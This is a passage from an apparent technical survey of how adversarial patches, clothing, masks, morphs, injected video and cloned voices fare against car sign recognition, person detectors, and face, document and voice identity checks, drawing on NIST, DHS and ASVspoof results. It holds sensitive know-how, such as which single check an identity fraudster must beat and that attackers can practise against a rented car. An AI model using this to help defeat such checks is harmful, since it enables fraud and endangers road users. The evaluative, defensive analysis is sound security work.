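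The attack was easier because the researchers knew the classifiers' parameters and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it in the expected way. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign, the American classifier misclassified 90% of images and gave the intended speed limit in 70%. The German classifier misclassified all of them and gave the intended speed limit in 60%. These classifiers also did not have to find the sign in the whole frame, as a production car must before it can read it.

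### Patches and clothing against person detectors

A detector may propose several overlapping boxes around one person, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to lower the scores of all of them. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a program pastes a pattern onto every person in a set of training photos and adjusts it until the detector's scores fall. To make clothes, the researchers repeat the pattern across cloth and simulate how the fabric bends and stretches.

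Adversarial designs have become less conspicuous over time. *PBCAT* (2025) traces them from a single printed patch to repeating textures that work from several angles, and then to patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a patterned T-shirt that succeeded 57% of the time in physical tests against YOLOv2, a detector now many generations old.

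Printed patches are much less effective at a distance, because they cover fewer pixels and their details blur. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test with 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro. The detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds people and ranks its detections, rose from 60% right next to the patch to 85% at nine metres. The patch was also less effective in brighter light. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), printed patches worked best between 1 and 1.5 metres. That range might help someone walk past a camera in a doorway, but it is of little use against a camera across a car park.

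*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test filmed from a moving car as it approached a person with an A4 patch on their chest. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, reliably found the person when they held blank paper. With the patch, it missed them for more than two seconds, from four metres away until the car reached them.

Covering four metres in more than two seconds is an average speed of under 7.2 km/h, not much faster than walking. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the same distance in 0.3 seconds, so its system would have to detect the person much earlier to stop in time. The test is therefore relevant to parking and slow traffic, but it does not show that a patch would cause a collision on an open road. It also used only a camera and one detector, without the other sensors and software that a car may have.

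How well a defence works depends on what the attacker wears. In the iPhone test, two defences that look for patches and suppress them removed nearly all of the patch's effect. A third, which had done well on digital images, often mistook people for patches and so hid them from the detector. Defences that look for a small, suspicious area can fail when the pattern covers a whole outfit. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports that one set of clothes defeated several such defences, both digitally and in the real world. Success against patches on A4 sheets therefore does not show that a defence works against clothing.

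Physical tests are also hard to repeat, because the light changes and people never stand in exactly the same place. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) displayed its patches on a flat screen to test every attack under the same conditions. This makes comparisons between patches fairer, but it also removes the folds and printing errors that would weaken a patch on a real T-shirt, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be on clothing.

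### Published attacks against production cars

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the model and ran it themselves. A commercial car is harder to attack, because its maker keeps the model secret and outsiders see only the car's final decision.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, were the first to report a successful attack on a production car's traffic sign recognition system. They used their own classifiers to design altered speed limit signs, then drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the researchers also counted as a success.

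The 40% applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection. The researchers started with about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television and photographed them from different angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the angles at which it could read the original sign, and then chose the final set by hand. Before this selection, they had expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on the car.

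Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried other researchers' published attacks on four commercial car models. Some attacks hide a real sign from the car, and others make it detect a sign that does not exist. The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack and recognition function, three times each.

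The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%. An attack that always worked against one function of one car could therefore have no effect elsewhere.

Three runs are too few to rule out moderate success in any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Together, the 28 failed combinations are stronger evidence, because they include 84 runs without a success. If the runs were independent and the average success rate in those combinations were above about 4%, 84 failures in a row would be very unlikely.

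Part of the gap between 6.67% and 51.6% comes from what the researchers measured. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, measured the share of images that a classifier got wrong. But a driver cares whether the car ultimately identifies the sign correctly, and the car may combine many images to do so.

### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four car models store a detected sign in memory and still treat it as present if the camera loses sight of it a moment later. This is sensible because a lorry can block the view of a sign at any time, but it affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways.

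To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory. To create a false sign, the attack has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, then

chance of hiding a sign = *pⁿ*

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Wang and colleagues use two to five detection moments. The table extends the calculation to ten for a very good hiding attack and a very poor creating attack.

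| Detection moments | Hiding, 90% success at each | Creating, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

With ten moments, the poor attack succeeds almost twice as often as the good one. To have a 90% chance of hiding the sign, the attacker would need to succeed about 99% of the time at each moment, compared with about 21% for a 90% chance of creating one.

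The same per-frame success rate can therefore pose very different risks, depending on how a car combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. If their abstract stickers worked in 84.8% of frames and the classifier read the sign correctly in the rest, a majority vote over five independent frames would misread the sign 97% of the time. A car that remembered a stop sign after reading it correctly in a single frame would miss it only 44% of the time, because the stickers would have to work in all five frames.

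The moments are not independent. If low sunlight makes a pattern work in one frame, it will probably help in the next frame too. If a pattern either worked at every moment or failed at every moment, memory would make no difference, and the rates would stay at 90% and 10%. The true rates for a given car should lie between these and the rates for independent moments, and closer to 90% and 10% if conditions change slowly as the car approaches.

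Carmakers can reduce false signs by requiring more than one detection before the system stores a sign. With ten independent moments and a rule of two detections, the chance of creating a false sign would fall from 65% to 26%, but the chance of hiding a real one would rise from 35% to 74%. A carmaker has to decide which mistake is worse, just as a bank does when it sets a fraud threshold.

Memory can explain only some of the failures in the commercial test, because it helps attacks that create signs. When one of these attacks failed on a car with memory, the more likely reason is that the pattern never fooled the car's model.

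### Newer attacks and attackers who can practise

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that a recognition system identifies as a particular road sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

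The pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests with different distances, angles, lighting and signs. On the commercial systems of two leading car brands, they succeeded 97% of the time. In a driving simulation, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier attacks never did. The simulated car was programmed to act on the signs it detected. In a car that only displays signs on the dashboard, the driver could notice the mistake.

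The 97% is consistent with the earlier 6.67% because the attacks were different, and Ma and colleagues designed theirs to transfer between models. The higher figure shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. The cars in the earlier test had resisted most of the attacks published by then, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the cars. Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a defence's good score against standard attacks is weak evidence for the same reason.

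The average also describes a careless attacker, who prints a published pattern without testing it. A bank's fraud model runs on the bank's servers, but anyone can buy or rent a popular car and try patterns on a private road until one works, much as Morgulis and colleagues did on their test track. An attacker who does this can use a method that works on only two combinations out of thirty, as long as one of them matches the victim's car. A fairer test of robustness would give skilled attackers the car, recent methods and several weeks to adapt them. The results would still apply only to the models and software versions tested, and four models are a small sample of the cars on the road.

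## Independent laboratory tests of face and document checks

Outsiders can seldom attack a bank's identity check thousands of times without permission, so much of the public evidence on these checks comes from laboratories that test products with the vendors' consent. A laboratory can run the same attacks on many products, so its results are more representative of the market than those of an attack on one model.

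### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A technology test runs software on stored images. The laboratory gives every product the same images, can use tens of thousands of them, and can repeat the test exactly. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that such a test involves no live camera or real users. It can't show, for example, that an app's instructions confuse people.

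A scenario test runs the complete system in a room that resembles the place where people would use it. Volunteers play the customers and staff play the criminals. The laboratory knows who is playing which role, so it can calculate both error rates. Howard and colleagues used this design to compare liveness checks in office light and low light. Its weakness is that staff choose the phones, the lighting and the fakes, and volunteers may be more patient than customers at home.

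An operational test measures a system in service with real customers, but nobody labels the attacks. If a bank's check accepts an impostor and no victim complains, the records show a genuine customer. The bank can measure how many people the system rejects, but usually not what share of attacks it misses. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, suggest that passport agencies get a first estimate of the right threshold from outside laboratories, then adjust it after their own operational tests.

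### How ISO/IEC 30107-3 counts errors

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. Its term for the fake that an attacker shows the camera is a presentation attack instrument. Printed photos, tablets and silicone masks are different kinds of instrument, and the laboratory works out a separate error rate for each:

APCER = attacks of one kind that the system accepts / all attacks of that kind

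BPCER = genuine presentations that the system rejects / all genuine presentations

The separate rates matter because an average depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 printed photos, 100 replayed videos and 100 masks, and a system accepts 47 masks, one video and no photos. The average is 16%, but a criminal who learns of the weakness will wear a mask and succeed 47% of the time. Testing 700 more printed photos, all rejected, would lower the average to 4.8% without making the system any safer.

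The standard contains no pass mark and no levels of difficulty, according to *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, a blog post by the face recognition company Paravision. iBeta, a commercial laboratory, created its own pass marks and three levels of attack, which the industry has adopted as a de facto standard. Paravision says a product must stop every attack to pass, but is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users. iBeta publishes only that a product passed, so a buyer can't tell whether it rejects 1% of genuine users or 15%.

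The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, also issues a certificate. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) added a programme for face verification in remote identity checks, with tests by laboratories that the group accredits.

### NIST's 2023 test of 82 algorithms

In early 2023, NIST tested 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers. All were passive, meaning they judge a picture or video without asking the user to do anything. Ngan and colleagues used about 20,000 attack presentations of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine ones. All nine kinds of attack had already been described publicly, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST did not intend to tell them which it would use.

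NIST reported each result in two ways. One is the share of attacks an algorithm misses when its threshold is set to reject 1% of genuine images. The other is the share of genuine images it rejects when its threshold is set to miss 1% of attacks. The table gives the best still-image result any algorithm achieved against each impersonation attack.

| Attack | Attack images | Attacks missed, at 1% BPCER | Genuine images rejected, at 1% APCER |
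|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 20% |

These figures make the field look better than it is. Each is the best result for its row among the 82 algorithms, but no algorithm led in every row, and a bank normally installs only one product. Only a small percentage of the algorithms showed notable ability. NIST also named an attack only if several developers could detect it, so the attacks named in the table are the ones that are easier to detect.

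In the zoomed photos, where the edges of the paper and the attacker's hands were out of view, every algorithm made more mistakes, and some made many more. The algorithms had probably learned to rely on edges and fingers, which an attacker can keep out of the frame. Attackers who only wanted to hide their own identity succeeded even more often. The best of the 27 algorithms built to detect them missed 62% of type 4 attacks when it rejected 1% of genuine images.

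Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the sum beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that combining networks barely helped against altered digits, but they had calculated those digits to fool a network. Nobody had designed NIST's photos and masks to beat these particular algorithms. Many algorithms also did better with video than with stills, though that finding rests on only 79 impersonation videos, ten of them of silicone masks.

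### The Homeland Security rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The 2025 rally took place at the Maryland Test Facility, which the government contractor SAIC runs for DHS through its Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (IDSL). Vendors entered systems in separate tracks for the three checks that a new customer goes through, and the published results identify each system by an alias. For each measure, DHS set a pass mark, which it calls a "threshold", and a stricter goal.

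In September 2026 DHS presented summary figures for all three tracks, which Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports:

| Track | Systems | Genuine users or documents accepted (median system) | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie matched to document photo | 16 | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Document check | 7 | 79% | 87% of forgeries (median system) |
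| Liveness check | 18 | 96% | 53% of the most successful kind of attack (median system) |

About one genuine user in four failed to complete the whole process, mostly because of the document check. Multiplying the three medians gives almost the same result, a completion rate of 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.75.

### Matching selfies to documents

Ten of the 16 selfie matchers met every pass mark, and five of those also met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems rejected more than half of all genuine users. Yevgeniy Sirotin of SAIC said the systems' configuration or trouble processing the images might explain such failures. Some systems failed earlier because they could not find and crop the face on the document. A poor result may therefore reflect bad integration rather than a weak face recognition model.

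The 99.99% figure covers more than 7.8 million impostor attempts, but a computer probably generated most of them by comparing volunteers' selfies with other volunteers' documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports 1,632 volunteers. Comparing each volunteer's selfie with everyone else's document, on three phones, would produce about 8 million pairs. These probably included many that no criminal would try, such as a young woman with an old man's licence.

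When the laboratory compared only people with similar demographics, the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high, and only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate. A system that normally accepts one stranger in 10,000 would accept about one in 900 strangers with similar demographics. If the comparisons were independent, a criminal with 100 stolen licences from people of the same age, sex and race would have about a 10% chance of matching at least one, compared with 1% for licences picked at random. The criminal could improve those odds by choosing the victim whose face is most similar, which demographic matching does not measure.

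### Checking documents

The document track had the worst results for genuine users. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes its test material as real and counterfeit IDs and smartphone images of them. The forgeries came through a collaboration with a Homeland Security investigations laboratory. Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine IDs, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one system met both pass marks.

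Individual systems failed in very different ways. System 5 rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. System 4 rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so a forged licence was at least three times as likely to be accepted as a real one. Changing System 4's threshold could not fix this because, at least on these images, it tended to score forgeries as more genuine than real IDs.

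Biometric Update's report on the track mentions IDs from Maryland and California, but DHS later described a sample of more than 1,900 IDs from all 50 states. Designs and security features vary by state, so a bank with customers across the country would want results for each state. The rules for the next round allow for such a breakdown.

### Checking for a live face

Eighteen systems entered the liveness track. Six were active, which means that the user has to do something, and 12 were passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these results for three of them:

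| System | Type | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Active | 0% | about 6% |
| A5 (Idemia Public Security) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| P9 (Paravision) | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

Only one of the 12 passive systems, P9, met the pass mark for APCER, compared with three of the six active systems. Two other passive systems came close. Paravision concluded that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option, but P9, its own product, is the only passive system whose result supports that.

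A2 stopped every attack but missed the 5% pass mark for BPCER by one point. Whether a bank should prefer it to P9 depends on how many applicants are criminals and what each mistake costs. Compared with P9, A2 rejects at least 5.5% more of the genuine users and accepts 1.7% fewer of the attacks. If 1% of applicants are attackers, A2 is the better choice only when an accepted attack costs at least

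(0.055 × 0.99) / (0.017 × 0.01) ≈ 320

times as much as a wrongful rejection. A bank that opens accounts with large credit limits might well accept that trade, while a social media company probably would not.

The median system stopped only 53% of the attacks made with the most successful instrument. DHS's choice to single out that instrument is right for estimating what a well-informed criminal could do, but the median system would stop a much larger share of real attacks if most criminals still hold up printed photos.

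### Why three checks do not multiply the protection

Usually only one of the three checks is a real obstacle to an attacker, so multiplying their miss rates does not show that almost no criminal gets through. That calculation would be correct only if an attacker had to beat all three checks by luck.

- A criminal with a forged licence that carries their own photo shows the camera their own living face. The selfie matches and the liveness check has nothing to find, so only the document check can stop them. The median system in the rally missed 13% of forgeries.
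- A criminal with a victim's genuine licence and a mask or video of the victim should pass the document check, and a good likeness will pass the match. Only the liveness check is left.
- A criminal who resembles the victim and uses the victim's genuine licence has to beat only the match.

Banks have further defences, such as checking whether the details on a document agree with official records, and the rally did not test those.

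### How much a clean result proves

No laboratory can show that a system's true APCER is zero. If a system accepts a share *p* of attacks, and *n* attacks are independent, it will stop all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With *n* = 150, *p* is 2.0%, so a system that stopped all 150 attacks may still let through about one in 50. *p* is approximately 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

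Attempts in real tests are seldom independent. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test to the ISO standard with 150 fake samples, 50 genuine ones and six people. If a system treats all 25 fakes of one person's face in much the same way, the test is closer to six independent attacks than to 150. If all the fakes of one face succeed or fail together, the upper limit on the true attack success rate is 39%, even when no fake succeeds in the test. With only 50 genuine samples, the true rate of rejecting genuine users (BPCER) could be almost 6% even if the system rejected none of them.

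The same reasoning applies to A2's 0% in the rally, the best result in the track. It is a good reason to think the system resists the attacks in the set, but the true rate could still be a little above zero.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

A low APCER describes a single attempt, and a criminal may make several. With *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

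1 − (1 − APCER)ᵏ

At Idemia's rate of 3.3%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.967¹⁰, or 28.5%. The table compares this with Paravision's result and with the median system's 47% on the most successful instrument.

| APCER | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 28.5% |
| 47% | 47% | 85.1% | 99.8% |

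Locking an applicant out after three failed attempts cuts the risk for the better systems by about two thirds, but it hardly helps a system with a 47% miss rate. It also does little against a criminal who starts again with a new phone and another stolen identity.

The 28.5% figure again relies on the weak assumption that attempts are independent. If a system always detects a particular mask, using that mask ten times is no more likely to succeed than using it once. If it never detects another mask, the criminal who owns that one will succeed every time. The figure is best read as the chance of success for someone who tries ten different fakes, each as good as the average one in the test. That person would still have to pass the other two checks.

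### Morphed photos

Morphs involve both document forgery and face matching. A morph is a single picture that blends the faces of two people. If a passport office prints one in a passport, both people can travel on a genuine document. Ngan and Grother add that criminals can put a morph on a fake document to defeat the matching step in a remote identity check. Phone apps can make morphs, and someone who doesn't know either person will usually mistake one for an ordinary photo.

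NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018. Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photo and look for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. In the July 2020 edition of *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues found that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a University of Bologna detector that missed only 5% of one set of morphs, which came from software that used the university's own methods.

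Five years later, in August 2025, NIST reported the same pattern with higher detection rates. The best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on, again with 1% false alarms, but well below 40% of morphs made with unfamiliar software. A vendor that tests its detector on its own morphs could therefore honestly report near-perfect results for a product that misses most of the morphs border guards see.

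Differential detectors compare the suspect photo with a second one known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border gate. Most use face recognition to check whether the two photos show the same person, so they depend less on the traces that a particular morphing program leaves. The best caught 72% to 90% of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. In 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented a leading detector that catches about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photos, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

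That false alarm rate is still high for an office that handles millions of photos. Nobody knows how common morphs are. If one photo in 10,000 were a morph, a million applications would contain 100 of them. The detector would catch 72 but also flag about 10,000 genuine photos, so fewer than 1% of the flagged photos would be morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page now ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the detector would flag about 3,000 genuine photos but miss more morphs. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which would at least produce an estimate of how common morphs are.

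Leading developers' face recognition algorithms have become much better at recognising genuine users over the past seven years, but their resistance to morphs has improved little, if at all. NIST measures that resistance by how often a morph matches both of the people in it, with the threshold set so that one stranger in 10,000 matches. A morph resembles both people, so a matcher that tolerates ageing, glasses and bad light will tend to accept it. Ngan hopes that algorithms able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs. The safest remedy is for passport offices to take the photo themselves, so that applicants cannot submit an altered one.

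### Injected video

NIST's liveness test, by Ngan and colleagues, used only input from real cameras and left out injection attacks. One such attack uses a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a camera but supplies a video the attacker has chosen. Ngan and colleagues noted that software on personal devices can't readily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one.

A buyer needs test results for both presentation attacks and injected video, because APCER does not measure the rate at which a system accepts injected video. Such video lacks the traces of paper and screens that a liveness check may rely on, so a system with a good APCER may still accept it. Conversely, software that looks for virtual cameras, the approach in *Virtual camera detection* (2025), can block injected video but still accept a silicone mask, because the person wearing it is in front of a real camera.

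CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers the second kind of test. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that it complements the ISO standard by defining injection methods, the fake media that testers inject and a framework for evaluating the results. The framework includes tests with genuine users. These tests matter because an app could stop all injection by refusing every phone that looks slightly unusual, but it would then also reject genuine users who own such phones.

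Independent studies of liveness services have found serious weaknesses. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) describes LiveBugger, a framework for attacking facial liveness checks with deepfakes, and reports that most of the representative systems tested were highly vulnerable. Adapting the deepfakes to the checks raised the attack success rate by up to 70%. The researchers also ran proof-of-concept attacks on real applications. Vendors have had almost five years to respond to these results, but deepfakes have also improved, and free tools can now swap faces during a live video.

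A common defense against live face swaps is to ask the user to do something unpredictable. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this defense in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with attacks. The researchers combined a passive detector with random requests and compared the results with those for a still face. Requests to turn the head or combine several gestures appeared to help most, while requests for facial expressions brought no clear gain. When users covered part of their face, the system did worse against one face-swapping program, FaceFusion, than with no request. The study is small and used the researchers' own system, so the ranking could change, but the results are a good reason to test each type of request before relying on it.

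A phone's motion sensors may also help to separate genuine selfie sessions from fake ones, because a hand-held phone moves slightly while its owner takes a selfie. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* offers a public dataset for testing this. Its fake sessions are stand-ins, such as recordings from a phone lying still, and the paper states that they do not amount to a complete test under CEN/TS 18099.

### Deepfakes and AI-made documents in the next rally

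In September 2026, DHS announced that it would extend the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The three existing tracks continue with harder material, including selfies taken in low light and foreign passports. DHS plans to update the liveness attacks regularly and test about twice a year. Systems for the document and selfie tracks were due by November 20, and the liveness and deepfake tests will run into 2027.

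Regular updates address a weakness of earlier tests. When the set of attacks is fixed, vendors can improve their scores by learning to detect those attacks in particular, as the Bologna result shows for morphs. But the laboratory still prepares the updated attacks in advance, whereas a criminal can change the fake after each rejection. Such adaptive attacks could succeed much more often, as they did against many image defences.

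In the deepfake track, each vendor will contribute 1,000 fake images that its own detector catches but that other detectors may miss. This should produce a varied collection quickly, but it will lack fakes that every vendor's detector misses unless they come from elsewhere. DHS is also asking other organisations for attack data, which could fill part of the gap. As DHS describes it, the track measures whether software recognises a fake image, not whether an app can stop an attacker from injecting one.

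In the document track, DHS counts a forgery as detected if the system crashes or returns an error on it. This is reasonable, since the criminal would not get an account, but a system that failed on every document would be credited with detecting every forgery. DHS also counts an error on a genuine document as a wrongful rejection, so the two rates make sense only together.

### What anonymous results and vendors' announcements conceal

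The 2025 results list companies under aliases, so buyers can judge the market overall but can't identify a particular product's results unless the company reveals its alias. Companies with good results tend to do so. Paravision, Idemia and Shufti have, as has Identy.io, the company behind A2, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A company that says nothing may have done badly or may never have entered. The aliases also change between tracks, so outsiders can't work out how one vendor's document check, matcher and liveness check would perform together. DHS will keep the aliases in the 2026 round and expects to publish names by default starting with the following round.

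A vendor's announcement of its test results can be accurate but misleading. DHS sorts its liveness attacks into three classes, which the vendor Facephi describes as printed photos and pictures on screens (class A), paper masks and video playback (class B), and sophisticated attacks that need special hardware and a large investment (class C). Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports the biometrics company Aware's announcement that its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B and its passive system, P2, blocked every attack in class C. But P9 was the only passive system to meet the pass mark for APCER, so P2 must have accepted too many of the simpler attacks, which most criminals can afford.

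Other announcements don't match the public record. Incode, which entered the document track, wrote that it covered deepfakes and injection attacks. Biometric Update mentioned only fraudulent documents in its account of the track, and DHS presented deepfake detection as new in 2026. Paravision wrote in a blog post that nobody had assessed document verification before the 2025 rally, but an earlier DHS programme had tested it with 12 participants and withheld the detailed results. Buyers can protect themselves by asking a vendor for its alias, both error rates for every class of attack, and the software version the laboratory tested.

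## Tests of voice recognition against replayed and cloned speech

A criminal can attack voice verification by playing a recording of the customer, by generating new speech in the customer's voice from typed text, or by converting their own speech into that voice. Cloning tools now need only a few seconds of the victim's speech, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026). Most public evidence on how well systems resist these attacks comes from research competitions and a few tests of real phone services.

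### From a voice to a score

When a customer enrols, a neural network converts their speech into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that recordings of one person produce vectors that point in similar directions. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the system converts the new speech and compares the two vectors, often by their cosine similarity:

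similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *aₙbₙ*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* is the enrolled vector, *b* is the caller's, and the bars stand for length. If each voice had only two numbers, an enrolled vector of (3, 4) and a caller's vector of (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A caller with the vector (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept the first caller and reject the second.

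Cloning software reproduces the traits that the vector captures, so a good clone also scores highly. Cautious services therefore add a second classifier, a spoofing detector, which checks for traces of speech software or a loudspeaker rather than the speaker's identity. Some also ask the caller to repeat a random phrase and check the words with speech recognition, which makes old recordings useless. The strictest design in Kassis and Hengartner's *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* requires a caller to pass all three checks. A fixed phrase such as "my voice is my password" gives less protection, because an attacker can replay one recording on every call.

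### Equal error rate and the joint measures

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where it rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of fakes. Suppose a detector scores 100 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, with higher scores for speech that seems genuine:

| Threshold | Genuine recordings rejected | Fakes accepted |
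|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 2 |

The equal error rate (EER) is 6%, meaning that at one threshold the detector accepts 6% of fake speech and rejects 6% of genuine speech. The EER is useful for comparing detectors, but a bank can't find that threshold without knowing which callers are fake, and it may not consider the two errors equally bad.

ASVspoof 5, the latest round of the main competition in this field, therefore ranks detectors by a cost:

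cost = 1.9 × share of genuine recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

The organisers assume that 5% of recordings are fakes and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. The false rejection rate therefore has a weight of (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9 relative to the false acceptance rate. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The ranking uses the lowest cost that any threshold could have achieved.

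A second track tests the detector and the speaker verifier together. Its main measure, the a-DCF, adds a term for ordinary impostors:

joint cost = 1.58 × customers rejected + 0.16 × other people accepted + 0.84 × fakes accepted

A system that rejects 2% of customers and accepts 1% of other people and 5% of fakes has a joint cost of about 0.075. An older measure, the t-DCF, scores a detector together with a fixed speaker verifier. The tandem EER is the error rate at the pair of thresholds where the three kinds of error are equally common.

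### How ASVspoof 5 made its attacks

The first ASVspoof round, in 2015, used ten kinds of synthetic and converted speech. For the 2017 round, volunteers replayed recordings through various devices in different places, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes a third round with neural speech generators and simulated replays. The 2021 round added compression and a separate track for deepfakes.

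Earlier rounds relied heavily on about 100 speakers recorded in an anechoic chamber. ASVspoof 5 uses nearly 2,000 people who read audiobooks aloud on their own equipment. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, explain how the organisers and outside contributors built the attacks:

1. One group of contributors built text-to-speech systems, and the organisers used their output to train stand-in detectors.
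2. A second group built cloning systems, tried them on the stand-ins and tuned them to be more effective.
3. This group then cloned a new set of speakers for the test. Some of the clones also went through adversarial filters, one of which (Malafide) targets detectors and another (Malacopula) speaker verifiers.

The final test has about 681,000 recordings and 16 attacks, seven of which use these filters. It is in effect a large transfer attack, because the contributors tuned their cloned speech on stand-in systems and never saw the entrants' systems.

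ASVspoof 5 has no replay attacks. Its telephone track is designed for fakes that go straight into the line without passing through the air, so a good result does not show that a detector would flag speech played into a phone from a loudspeaker.

### What the detectors achieved

The organisers supplied two baseline detectors that had done well in earlier rounds, and 53 teams took part. These are the results for detectors alone:

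| Detector | Training data | EER | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | Challenge data only | 36.0% | 0.83 |
| AASIST (baseline) | Challenge data only | 29.1% | 0.71 |
| Best entry, T32 | Challenge data only | 8.6% | 0.24 |
| Best entry, T45 | Outside data allowed | 2.6% | 0.075 |

The baselines were at a disadvantage because the contributors had tuned attacks against stand-in detectors that included both baseline designs. The best entries with outside data used speech foundation models, already trained on huge collections of ordinary speech. In the joint track, the organisers' speaker verifier had a cost of 0.69 without a detector. The best complete systems reduced this to 0.28 with challenge data and 0.076 with outside data.

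Newer cloning technology was not always harder to detect. MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, was the hardest attack for entries limited to the challenge data but one of the easiest for the foundation models. The hardest for the foundation models was YourTTS, a free cloning model. The adversarial attack Malafide made one clone much harder to detect for entries limited to the challenge data, but outside data narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks.

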